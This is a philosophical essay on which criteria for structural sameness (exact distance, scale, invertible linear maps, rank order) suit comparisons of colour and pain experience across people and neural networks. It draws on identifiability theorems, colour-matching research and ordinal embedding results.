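Philosophers faced the question of scale again when they began to compare neural networks. Paul Churchland proposed that what a pattern of activity represents depends on its position relative to other patterns, in a space with one dimension for each unit. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units have different spaces, so we cannot say that a position in one is the same as a position in another. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying how they encoded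 the input and how many internal units each network had. For each network they listed the distances between all pairs of activity patterns, then correlated the lists. Networks of different sizes arranged the colours in much the same way. Townsend (2023) has since extended the method and used it to evaluate Churchland's account alongside rival accounts of what networks represent.

Multiplying every distance in one list by the same positive number does not change its correlation with another list, so Laakso and Cottrell in effect ignored overall scale. Adding a constant to every distance does not change the correlation either. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 correlate perfectly, although the largest distance is three times the smallest in the first list and only 18% larger than the smallest in the second. So even a perfect correlation does not quite show that two networks are the same up to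 scale.

There are good reasons to ignore scale in networks. Replacing every unit with four identical copies doubles all distances between activity patterns, because the square of each difference now counts four times, but it adds no information. In a common type of network, whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, an engineer can also double the activity of a whole layer and halve the strength of the connections leading out of it without changing any output. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) also expect a measure of similarity between networks to ignore overall scale, though they give no separate argument for this. They normalise their own measure so that it does.

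The four copies would make a difference in a noisy system. If each copy had independent noise, the signals would be twice as far apart, but the noise along the line between them would stay the same. The number of just-noticeable steps between them would therefore double. Extra neurons can make a brain more sensitive in this way, as long as their noise is not all shared. The absolute size of the distances can therefore affect what a brain can do, even though it makes no difference in a deterministic network.

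### A colour space at half size

Suppose now that all of Ben's colour differences are half as large as Ann's. What this means depends on the unit of measurement. If the unit is the just noticeable difference, Ben has half as many steps between any two colours, and mixes up shades that Ann can tell apart. Since colour has three dimensions, he can distinguish only about an eighth as many colours. This difference is easy to detect, but it does not make Ben's world look washed out. His world resembles a picture printed in fewer shades, which may still contain a pure white and a deep black. The case also does not clearly separate the exact-distance criterion from the scale criterion. If the items in each structure are all the qualities a person can discriminate, Ben has fewer items than Ann, so no one-to-one mapping exists under any criterion. Ann and Ben are the same under the scale criterion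 only if one compares a fixed set of colours, such as eight paint samples, or treats colour space as continuous.

In another version of the case, Ben's noise is also half of Ann's, so he discriminates exactly the same colours as she does and gives the same answers in every similarity test. A structuralist who counts just noticeable differences, or one who accepts the scale criterion, then has to say that Ann and Ben have the same colour space. Ben's colours could look washed out only if felt differences had an absolute size that neither ratios nor discrimination can reveal.

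Many people will still feel that Ben must be missing something, because they imagine his world as washed out. That image comes from experiences such as looking at a faded photograph, whose colours fill only a small part of the viewer's colour space and can be compared with brighter colours elsewhere or in memory. Ben's colours fill his whole colour space, so he has no brighter ones to compare them with. If Ann woke up one day with all colour differences halved, she might well notice, but only because the new colours lay closer together than the ones she remembered. The ratios within her experience would then have changed, so a defender of the scale criterion could agree that something was different. If the remembered differences had halved too, she would notice nothing.

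A defender of exact distances can answer with a simpler pair of creatures, one that sees only black and white and one that sees only two barely different greys. Each has two colour experiences with one distance between them. Any two such structures are the same up to scale, so the scale criterion implies that the creatures have the same experiences, which is hard to believe. A defender of the scale criterion can reply that the greys are barely different only by the standard of human colour space, where many other shades lie further apart, and that the second creature has no other shades. Measuring distances in just noticeable differences doesn't help the defender of exact distances, because each creature's two qualities are one step apart.

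The washed-out world can also make sense to a comparativist if colours are part of a larger structure. Ben's colour differences might be half as large as Ann's, relative to the differences each experiences between sounds, shapes or textures. Ann and Ben would then have different structures under the scale criterion, applied to experience as a whole. This requires that distances in different senses be comparable, and the evidence for that is mixed. Fleming and Shea observe that the similarity of one thing's colour to another thing's size may not figure in experience, yet people can judge how well a sound goes with a shape. Just noticeable differences cannot provide the comparison because, as Rosenthal points out, no visual stimulus is ever just noticeably different from a sound. One could stipulate that a step in loudness is as large as a step in brightness, but Isaac found the same kind of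 assumption untestable within a single sense.

### Comparing pains

The choice of criterion matters more for pain than for colour. Lee and Fink include the different magnitudes of pain among the structural features of experience. Suppose two creatures have pains in the same proportions, but the second creature's pains are all half as intense as the first's. A structuralist who accepts the scale criterion has to say that corresponding pains feel the same, because the two sets of pains have the same structure. The worst pain of one creature is then as bad as the worst pain of the other. This is a stronger claim than the one a comparativist might be expected to make, that there is no fact about which creature suffers more. It implies that there could not be a creature whose pains matched human pains in every proportion but never rose above mild discomfort.

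Counting just noticeable differences would allow for such a creature. Rosenthal holds that experimenters can find these differences for stimuli that cause pain, so they could count the steps from the weakest pain to a given one and compare the totals across people or even species. But the count seems to measure how finely someone distinguishes pains rather than how much the pains hurt. A person who learned to distinguish burns more finely would have more steps between a mild burn and a severe one, and nobody would conclude that the severe burn now hurt more. A drug that blurred the differences between pains would lower the count but might not relieve any pain. And a deterministic machine, if it could feel pain at all, would have no limit on the number of steps between its mildest pain and any worse one.

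A comparativist can give a better answer by comparing pain with other experiences. If one creature's worst pain is a hundred times as intense as its mildest itch and another's is only ten times as intense, their experiences differ in structure even if we ignore overall scale. The two views then disagree only about creatures whose feelings, pleasures as well as pains, are all weaker by the same factor. An absolutist will say that such a creature suffers less, and that this matters morally even if no test could reveal it, while a comparativist will deny that "less" refers to anything here.

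For artificial networks, the comparativist has the stronger position. As described above, an engineer can double the activity in a layer of some networks and halve the strength of its outgoing connections, leaving every output unchanged. Suppose a network of this kind could suffer, and the intensity of its pain depended on absolute distances between patterns of activity in that layer. The engineer could then double its suffering without changing anything it did. The absolutist might avoid this result by measuring the activity relative to the strength of the outgoing connections, but that replaces absolute distances with a ratio.

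## Sameness up to invertible linear maps

An engineer who can double the activity of a whole layer without changing any output can also stretch the layer in only one direction. This stretch changes the ratios of the distances between patterns of activity as well as their overall size, so the structure is different by the scale criterion but the same by the linear criterion. The main argument for the linear criterion is that such a stretch need not change anything the network does.

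### A twin network

Let $X$ be a table of a layer's activity, with one row for each item and one column for each unit, and let $W$ be the weights leading to the next layer, which receives $XW$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(XM)(M^{-1}W) = XW.$$

A network with activity $XM$ and outgoing weights $M^{-1}W$ therefore passes on the same signals as one with activity $X$ and outgoing weights $W$. Kornblith and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason for wanting a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps, but they then argue against such measures.

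Suppose the four shades $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ from the earlier example are the activity of two units, and let $M$ stretch the activity of the first unit fourfold:

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\\0&2\\3&3\end{bmatrix},\quad M=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad M^{-1}W=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.25\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both networks pass on $(0,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,-2)$ and $(9,0)$ for the four shades. The twin's activity in this layer is the stretched copy from the earlier table, in which $C$ rather than $B$ is closest to $A$. If distance in this layer measured similarity, the shade most like $A$ would be $B$ in one network and $C$ in the other. Yet both networks give the same answer to every question, including questions about which shades are alike.

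To build the twin, the engineer also has to make the layer produce $XM$. If its units only turn negative inputs into zero, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by four is enough. Maps that mix units are possible only where there is no such nonlinear step. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have many places without one. For example, their attention mechanism multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors to determine which earlier words matter for the current one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys without changing these products. Many models encode word order by rotating both kinds of vector, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

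Functionalists hold that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is. Each state of the first network corresponds to one state of the twin that results from the same inputs and leads to the same outputs. A functionalist should therefore say the two networks have the same experiences, if they have any. But a functionalist who also thinks distances in this layer fix phenomenal character, and who uses the isometry, scale or rank-order criterion, has to say the experiences differ. Yao and colleagues state a general rule that supports the first verdict. If a change of parameters alters some quantity but not the network's function, that quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the model. On their view, a criterion of sameness must therefore allow at least the transformations that the architecture can already undo.

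Adopting the linear criterion would resolve the conflict, but the functionalist could instead deny that distance between activity patterns is the relevant kind of similarity. The twin makes the same similarity judgments as the original network, so a quality space built from those judgments is the same for both by every criterion. This fits Paßler and Doerig's view that content depends on the surrounding computations. If so, the twin case shows that raw distances in a layer are poor evidence about experience, but it doesn't settle which criterion applies to the quality space itself. A structuralist who is not a functionalist can accept that the two networks differ.

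### What identical behaviour implies

For the last layer of many networks, invertible linear maps are the only changes that behaviour cannot reveal. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models that compute the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(f(x)\cdot g(y)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\bigl(f(x)\cdot g(y')\bigr)}.$$

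Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector the model has learned for each possible output. Both have $k$ dimensions. In language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, always gives the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs $y$ and $y_0$ is then the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels from this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

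$$\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)\cdot f(x)=\bigl(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\bigr)\cdot f'(x).$$

Now take $k$ such pairs of outputs, and make the difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The $k$ equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x).$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so one invertible linear map relates the two models' representations of every input.

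The diversity condition is the assumption that some choice of pairs makes both matrices invertible. It requires at least $k+1$ possible outputs. A network that chooses among eleven colour words can meet it only if its last layer has ten dimensions or fewer. GPT-2 meets it easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

Behaviour constrains representations less in earlier layers. The layers that follow are nonlinear, so they may be able to undo nonlinear distortions as well as linear ones. The functionalist's reason for ignoring linear maps would then also apply to many other continuous maps, which would lead past the linear criterion towards the topological one. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) found a condition that limits this freedom. If the later layers hardly distort distances, and perfectly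 trained models always give the same outputs, then the models' representations in the earlier layer are nearly the same up to rotation, reflection and shift. The more the later layers distort distances, the larger the possible mismatch. The twin network is consistent with this result because its outgoing weights shrink one direction fourfold relative to the original's.

### When behaviour is only nearly the same

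Models trained separately never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when the probabilities are merely close. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which standard training in effect minimises. They constructed pairs of models that give the same output the highest probability for every input but arrange the outputs differently in space. Lengthening the output vectors shrinks the probabilities of all the other outputs towards zero in both models, so those outputs add almost nothing to the divergence. In one series of pairs the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, yet the representations remained almost completely unrelated. Their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets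 of points perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose last layer had only two dimensions. In one classifier, the representations of truck images lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same loss on test images, 1.18 and 1.19, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. For a structuralist, this is like disagreeing about whether orange lies between red and yellow or between red and blue, and the difference does not show in overall performance on the task.

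A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Differences between logits are logarithms of probability ratios, so they can be large even between outputs that are both very unlikely. If $\delta$ is the root-mean-square distance between two models' logits, their mean canonical correlation is at least

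$$1-\frac{\delta^2}{k\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits in the least variable of the $k$ directions they occupy. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence also limits $\delta^2$, provided that no output has a probability below some number $\tau$, but the limit is $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million.

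The difference matters when engineers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher". On artificial data with seven categories, Nielsen and colleagues' students were all 99.9% accurate, but those trained on the divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with their teacher, compared with 0.999 for those trained on logits. On images of birds, the students trained on the divergence learned the categories, but a linear readout of their last layer was only slightly better than chance at identifying attributes such as the colour of a bird's crest.

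So a machine that names colours as people do may still arrange them differently, even by the linear criterion. The probabilities it assigns to the wrong names would be better evidence. For example, we could check whether it assigns "red" a higher probability than "blue" for an orange patch.

### Colour matching in people

Research on human colour vision has long used something like the linear criterion. In a colour-matching experiment, a person sees a test light on one half of a disc and adjusts the amounts of three fixed lights, called primaries, on the other half until the two halves look the same. For some test lights, this works only if one primary is moved to the test side, where it counts as a negative amount. Hermann Grassmann set out the laws of such matches in 1853. Two lights that match still match when the same light is added to both, or when both become brighter by the same factor.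 The amount of each primary needed to match a mixture of two lights is therefore the sum of the amounts needed to match each light alone.

Under these laws, every light has three coordinates, whose values depend on the choice of primaries. An invertible three-by-three matrix converts the coordinates for one set of primaries into those for another, and no matching experiment can show that either set of coordinates is the right one. To make calculation easier, the designers of the 1931 international colour standard converted matching data from W. D. Wright and John Guild into coordinates for three imaginary primaries, which no real light could produce.

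Changing the primaries changes the distances between lights but not which lights match, just as in the twin network. Measuring how different two lights look requires further data, such as the discrimination thresholds and judgments of notable difference described above. In 1942, David MacAdam measured how far a colour could move in the 1931 diagram before an observer noticed. The limits formed ellipses whose size and direction varied greatly across the diagram, so equal distances in the diagram represented very unequal differences in appearance.

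The linear criterion is right for matching because a match shows only that two lights look the same. People also judge how similar different-looking lights are, and these judgments remove much of the freedom that matching leaves. Austen Clark's description of orange, quoted at the start, shows what a structuralist would lose by ignoring them. Linear maps preserve the facts that red and yellow lights mix to orange, and that orange and turquoise lights can mix to white. They do not preserve the fact that orange is more like red than like green. A structuralist who adopts the linear criterion therefore gives up the comparisons that made structuralism attractive in the first place. (The criterion also allows a colour space more mappings onto itself, which makes it harder to tell qualities apart by structure alone.)

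### More units than colours

The linear criterion has a further problem when a network has many units and researchers test it on few items. Let $s(X,Z)$ be any measure of how similar a representation $X$ is to another representation $Z$, and suppose that replacing $X$ with $XM$ never changes the result if $M$ is invertible. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if $X$ and $Y$ are two representations of the same $n$ items in $p$ units, and both have rank $n$, then

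$$s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

Rank $n$ means that no item's pattern of activity is a weighted sum of the other items' patterns. This requires at least as many units as items.

To prove this, we add $p-n$ rows to $X$ to make an invertible square matrix $\hat{X}$, which is possible because the $n$ rows of $X$ are independent. We do the same with $Y$ to get $\hat{Y}$, and let $M=\hat{X}^{-1}\hat{Y}$. Then $\hat{X}M=\hat{Y}$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are $XM=Y$. So $Y$ is an invertible linear transformation of $X$, and a measure that ignores such transformations must give both the same score. If a shift is also allowed, $n-1$ units are enough for $n$ items, which is why the earlier example in a plane needed four points.

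Suppose researchers show 93 colours to a network and record a layer of 4,096 units. The 93 patterns will almost certainly be linearly independent, if only because of tiny differences. By the linear criterion, the layer then has the same colour structure as nearly any other layer of that size, including one in an untrained network with random weights. It even has the same structure as itself with the labels shuffled, so that the pattern for red counts as the pattern for green. Since almost any layer can meet this criterion, meeting it is as uninformative as sharing the purely abstract structure in Newman's objection.

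Comparing the network with a person doesn't help, because the result is the same for every network whose patterns for the 93 colours are linearly independent. Human colour space has three dimensions, so the 93 colours are not independent there, and no invertible linear map can turn the network's patterns into them. The network therefore fails the strict criterion, however well its most important directions match human colour experience. If we allow maps that aren't invertible, every such network passes, because some linear map from the layer to human colour space fits all 93 colours exactly, even if the patterns are random.

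Kornblith and colleagues also tested linear measures on trained networks. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points, then checked whether each layer was more similar to its counterpart in another network than to any other layer in that network. Canonical correlation identified the right layer 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how they averaged the correlations. Their own measure, centred kernel alignment, identified it 99.3% of the time. This measure compares tables of similarities between items and ignores only rotations and overall scale.

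A defender of the linear criterion can reply that the test needs more items. With 4,096 units, a linear map plus a shift can fit any 4,097 independent patterns, so a real test needs at least 4,098 colours. Researchers can easily show a machine that many, but a person who compared every pair would have to make 8.4 million judgments. Kornblith and colleagues' results for translation models support this reply. With 75,804 tokens, canonical correlation found the right layer between 85% and 95% of the time, and it did better than the linear version of their own measure at three of the four places they recorded from in each layer.

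The defender could also restrict the class of maps. One way is to allow linear maps only between the few directions in which activity varies most. But stretching a layer changes which directions those are, so this method relies on distances that the linear criterion is supposed to ignore. A better way is to allow only maps that the outgoing weights undo, as in the results on identical behaviour. The two networks' output vectors then determine the map, so nobody can choose it to fit the colours, and a layer with shuffled labels fails the test. This works only for systems with the same set of outputs, such as two language models that share a vocabulary, so it can't compare a language model with a person.

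### What training adds

Kornblith and colleagues' deeper objection is that how a network learns depends on the scale of its activity in different directions. In ordinary training, a step changes each outgoing weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. If only the outgoing weights change, a step on one item therefore alters the network's response to that item in proportion to the sum of the squared activities the item produces. In the original two-unit network this sum is 1 for $B$ and 4 for $C$, so the network learns about $C$ four times as fast. In its twin the sum is 16 for $B$ and still 4 for $C$, so the twin learns about $B$ four times as fast. The two networks would stop behaving alike once they were trained further. Rotating the activity would leave the learning speeds unchanged, and enlarging it uniformly would change only the overall speed.

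A functionalist could count the capacity to learn as part of a network's function and conclude that the twins differ. But the difference depends on the learning rule. An engineer could keep the twins alike throughout training by giving each direction its own step size. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, describes a rule, the natural gradient, that compensates for stretching automatically. Many networks also stop learning once they are in use. It would be strange if what such a network experienced now depended on how its weights would change under training that nobody was going to run. The objection is stronger for brains, which keep learning and whose learning rules nobody can rewrite.

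In practice, training seems to make networks more similar than the linear criterion requires. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of the language model Pythia-160M trained from different starting points. After the best rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch was 15.0% of the diameter of the space. Allowing any linear map reduced it only to 13.1%. For a pair of models trained to fill in missing parts of images, the reduction was larger, from 10.9% to 3.6%. Separately trained networks are therefore usually much more alike than a network and its artificially stretched twin could be, though such a twin remains possible.

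### Does a language model have its own inner product?

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors, and it determines lengths, angles and distances. Researchers usually choose the Euclidean one, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. If a network had an inner product of its own, structuralists could use the distances given by that inner product instead of Euclidean distances, and the twin network would no longer be a problem.

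*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how arbitrary the Euclidean choice can be. It studies simple recommendation systems that give each user and each item a vector and multiply the two to predict the user's interest. Stretching one dimension of the item vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the user vectors leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the angles between items, which engineers commonly use to measure similarity. In one case, a permissible rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Penalising large user vectors and large item vectors separately during training removes this freedom and makes the solution unique up to rotation. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting angles are the best measure of similarity.

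Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a less arbitrary choice for language models, the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes its purpose, which is to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary, the causal inner product of two output vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\langle u,v\rangle = u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

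This makes the vocabulary vary equally in every direction. If an engineer stretches the output vectors, $\Sigma$ changes to compensate exactly, so a model and its twin have the same causal inner products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the idea as choosing, from all the twin models with the same output probabilities, the one whose Euclidean inner product is the causal one. A functionalist could therefore use definite distances without having to say that twins differ in experience.

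However, these distances depend on the vocabulary, so adding thousands of chemical terms could change how similar "red" is to "orange". The method also fails when there are too few items. If 93 independent patterns vary equally in every direction they occupy, every pair is equally far apart, so no similarities remain. This is another form of the problem in Kornblith and colleagues' theorem.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the causal inner product applies only to output vectors, and proposes an "atomic" inner product for the layers inside a model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) tests this proposal on 128 randomly chosen entities from the database Wikidata. By the Euclidean measure, even unrelated entities look somewhat similar, because their representations share one dominant direction. By the atomic measure, the angles between the representations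 centre on about 90 degrees, which corresponds to zero similarity. The atomic measure therefore removes spurious similarities, but a comparison of colours would need evidence that the remaining similarities are correct, and this test does not provide it.

Yao and colleagues prove that, for some parts of a transformer, no inner product fixed in advance can work. Doubling every query and halving every key doesn't change what the model does, but it multiplies any inner product of two queries by four, so the only rule that stays the same is one that gives zero for every pair. The proof does not exclude inner products calculated from the model's own vectors, such as the causal inner product. It also does not apply to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, because this rescaling leaves it unchanged. The right criterion may therefore vary from one part of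 a model to another, and structuralists would have to say which part matters for experience.

Other recent work looks for the privileged geometry in a model's outputs. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two representations are close if they lead to similar probabilities. The resulting geometry is not Euclidean, and there are two natural ways to find the midpoint between two representations. In a model that matches captions to images, one midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, while the other gives an even mixture of the pictures that suit either caption.

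Picozzi uses the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily one could use samples to tell two sets of probabilities apart. The statistician Nikolai Chentsov proved that it is the only metric, up to overall scale, that meets a natural requirement about preserving statistical information. Across ten language models, the order of the distances between texts agreed much better in the outputs (an average rank correlation of 0.88) than in the middle layers (0.62). Stretching the layers without changing the models' behaviour reduced agreement between the layers but left agreement between the outputs unchanged.

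Functionalists therefore need not accept the linear criterion. They can apply the scale criterion to distances between outputs, which are the same for a network and its twin. But the next word is a poor guide to colour, because a text about a red ball and one about a green ball may both continue with "and", making the distance between their outputs zero at that point. To recover colour similarities, functionalists would have to compare everything the model might go on to say about each ball. What a colour is like would then depend on the system's dispositions to respond, which is much closer to behaviourism than neurophenomenal structuralists intend. They look for the structure of colour experience in areas such as V4, many processing steps before speech.

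## Sameness of rank order

The rank-order criterion counts two structures as the same only if their pairs of items fall in the same order from most to least similar. It ignores everything else about the distances. An invertible linear map can change this order, for example by turning a space in which orange is closer to red than to green into one in which it is closer to green. The two spaces would then not count as the same. The main argument for the criterion is that people's similarity judgments support only an order. Almost anyone can tell that orange is more like red than like green, but hardly anyone can say whether orange differs from green three or four times as much as it differs from red. If people experience only which differences are greater, a structuralist has no reason to put more than that into the structure of experience.

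Experiments that rely on order need few assumptions. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, ask people repeatedly which of two stimuli is more like a third. They assume that people choose the more similar stimulus more often, but not that a given frequency corresponds to a given distance. Picking the odd one out gives the same kind of information. Someone who picks violet from violet, red and orange has judged that red and orange are each more like the other than like violet.

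Such judgments can still refute a hypothesis about structure. Suppose people find $x$ more like $y$ than like $z$, $z$ more like $x$ than like $y$, and $y$ more like $z$ than like $x$. Write $xy$ for the dissimilarity between $x$ and $y$. If dissimilarity were the same in both directions, $xy$ would be smaller than $xz$, $xz$ smaller than $yz$, and $yz$ smaller than $xy$, which is impossible, so no arrangement of points fits these judgments. Victor and colleagues also test whether dissimilarities could be lengths of paths along a branching tree. A line is the simplest such tree, so if the judgments fail this test, the quality space must have more than one dimension.

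### Nonmetric multidimensional scaling

Psychologists have built quality spaces from order alone since the 1960s. Roger Shepard published a practical method in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal gave it its standard form in 1964. The method, nonmetric multidimensional scaling, starts by placing the items anywhere in a space with a chosen number of dimensions and measuring the distances $d_{ij}$ between them. It then finds the numbers $\hat d_{ij}$ that are closest to these distances but never decrease as the judged dissimilarity goes up. The mismatch between the two sets of numbers is called stress:

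$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}.$$

The computer moves the points slightly to reduce the stress, calculates new values of $\hat d_{ij}$, and repeats both steps until the stress stops falling. Researchers usually try several starting positions, because the procedure can stop before the stress is as low as possible. They also usually try several numbers of dimensions.

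Suppose a person's judgments rank the pairs of shades $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ in the same order as the original arrangement in the earlier table (AB, AC, BC, CD, BD, AD), and the computer starts from the copy stretched fourfold. Its distances, in that order, are 4.00, 2.00, 4.47, 12.04, 8.54 and 12.37. The first two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 3.00, and likewise replaces 12.04 and 8.54 with 10.29. The stress is 0.14, and moving $B$ towards $A$ would reduce it. The original and the copy in which only $D$ moved both have a stress of zero, so the method can't distinguish them.

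Low stress means little if the space has too many dimensions. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that points in $n-2$ dimensions can match any order of the dissimilarities among $n$ items, so four shades can always be fitted perfectly in a plane. A close fit for 93 colours in three dimensions is informative, because a perfect fit is guaranteed only with 91 dimensions.

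Austen Clark's *Sensory Qualities* (1993) gave this method a central place in the philosophy of experience. Clark starts from what people can discriminate and which things they find more alike, uses multidimensional scaling to arrange the qualities in a space, and identifies each quality by its place there. If the input to the scaling is only a rank order, a structuralist who follows Clark needs to know how precisely that order fixes each quality's place.

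### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use rank order to compare people's judgments with brain activity. In representational similarity analysis, they record a pattern of activity for each stimulus, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli, and enter the results in a dissimilarity matrix. They make a second matrix from people's judgments, list the entries of both in the same order of pairs, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. To test whether the agreement could be due to chance, they shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high.

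In one experiment described by Fleming and Shea, researchers did this for 118 pictures of objects, which gives 6,903 pairs. They made a matrix for the activity in a small sphere around each point in the brain, and compared each matrix with people's judgments of how similar the objects were in shape, colour and function. Activity in different regions matched different kinds of similarity.

Many researchers use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each entry with its rank. If there are $m$ pairs and no ties, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$, the correlation is

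$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k \delta_k^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation equals 1 exactly when the two matrices have the same rank order. It is unchanged by any transformation that keeps larger entries larger, whereas the correlation that Laakso and Cottrell used for their networks is unchanged only by rescaling and adding a constant. Spearman's suits brain recordings because nobody knows whether twice the distance between activity patterns should correspond to twice the felt difference. It also suits them because they are noisy. Independent noise of the same strength in every pattern adds the same amount on average to every squared distance, which changes their ratios but not their order.

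Two structures can have a high Spearman correlation without meeting the rank-order criterion. The stretched copy of the four shades twice swaps the ranks of two pairs that are next to each other in the ranking, so the sum of the squared differences in rank is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.89. Most researchers would welcome a correlation that high, but in this copy the shade most like $A$ is $C$ instead of $B$. A structuralist who accepts such a correlation as good enough also faces the earlier problem that approximate sameness is not transitive.

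### How much freedom order leaves

With few items, the distances can vary greatly without changing their order. The shade $D$ can move any distance outwards from $(3,3)$ along the diagonal, and the six distances stay in the same order. The rank-order criterion therefore treats these cases as the same, whether $D$ is slightly or vastly unlike the other three shades. Many people will feel that this difference is part of experience, since they notice how much less green is like red than orange is, as well as the order.

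A defender of the criterion can answer that "much less" reflects comparisons with other shades. If we add a fifth shade, $E$, at $(1.6, 1.6)$, the distance from $D$ to $E$ has to stay between the distance from $B$ to $E$, which is 1.71, and the distance from $A$ to $C$, which is 2. If the other four shades stay where they are, $D$ can move along the diagonal only between about $(2.81, 2.81)$ and $(3.01, 3.01)$, whereas its range was unlimited without $E$.

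Psychologists conjectured in the 1960s that a large number of items would remove nearly all the freedom, and Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved it. Suppose items $x_1,\dots,x_n$ lie in a region $U$ of a Euclidean space with $k$ dimensions, and points $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in a bounded part of a space with the same number of dimensions have all their distances in the same order. As more and more items fill $U$, there are always an enlargement factor $\lambda_n$, a rotation or reflection $R_n$ and a shift $b_n$ for which

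$$\max_i \lVert y_i-(\lambda_n R_n x_i+b_n)\rVert \to 0.$$

In a densely filled Euclidean quality space, the order of the distances approximately determines the whole arrangement, up to scale. So two structures that are the same by the rank-order criterion are nearly the same by the scale criterion too.

The theorem requires the region to be bounded, open and in one piece. Openness means that the items cannot all lie on a surface within the space. An example with greys on a line shows why the region must be in one piece. If one group lies between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, moving the second group to between 20 and 21 roughly doubles the gap between the groups, yet every pair keeps its rank, however many greys each group contains. Kleindessner and Luxburg also needed the region to have a fairly regular shape, such as a finite number of overlapping balls.

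Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, relaxed the requirement on shape and extended the theorem to triples, in which people say only which of two items is closer to a third. This makes experiments easier, since 93 colours give about 9.1 million comparisons between two pairs but only 389,298 comparisons of triples. Arias-Castro also showed that far fewer comparisons can be enough if researchers choose some items as landmarks, because the number of comparisons need only grow slightly faster than the number of items.

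### Why order can fix ratios

Le Gouic (2015), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, gives a short proof of the result mentioned earlier, that in a geodesic space the order of the distances fixes their ratios. Any two points $w$ and $x$ in such a space have a midpoint, which is equally far from both, and no other point is closer to both. These properties depend only on the order of the distances, so a mapping that preserves order must send midpoints to midpoints. The midpoint between $w$ and the first midpoint marks a quarter of the distance from $w$ to $x$, the next marks an eighth, and repeating this turns the line from $w$ to $x$ into a ruler with marks as fine as one likes. Order also determines which length on the ruler equals any other distance in the space, and therefore the ratio between any two distances.

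With finitely many items, the exact midpoint is usually missing and the nearest item has to serve instead, so errors build up at each halving. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) limits these errors for items on a line of length 1. If the items include both ends and no part of the line is further than $\alpha$ from an item, then any other arrangement on a line with the same order of distances is a uniformly enlarged, shifted or reflected copy in which every item is misplaced by less than

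$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{3}{2}\right).$$

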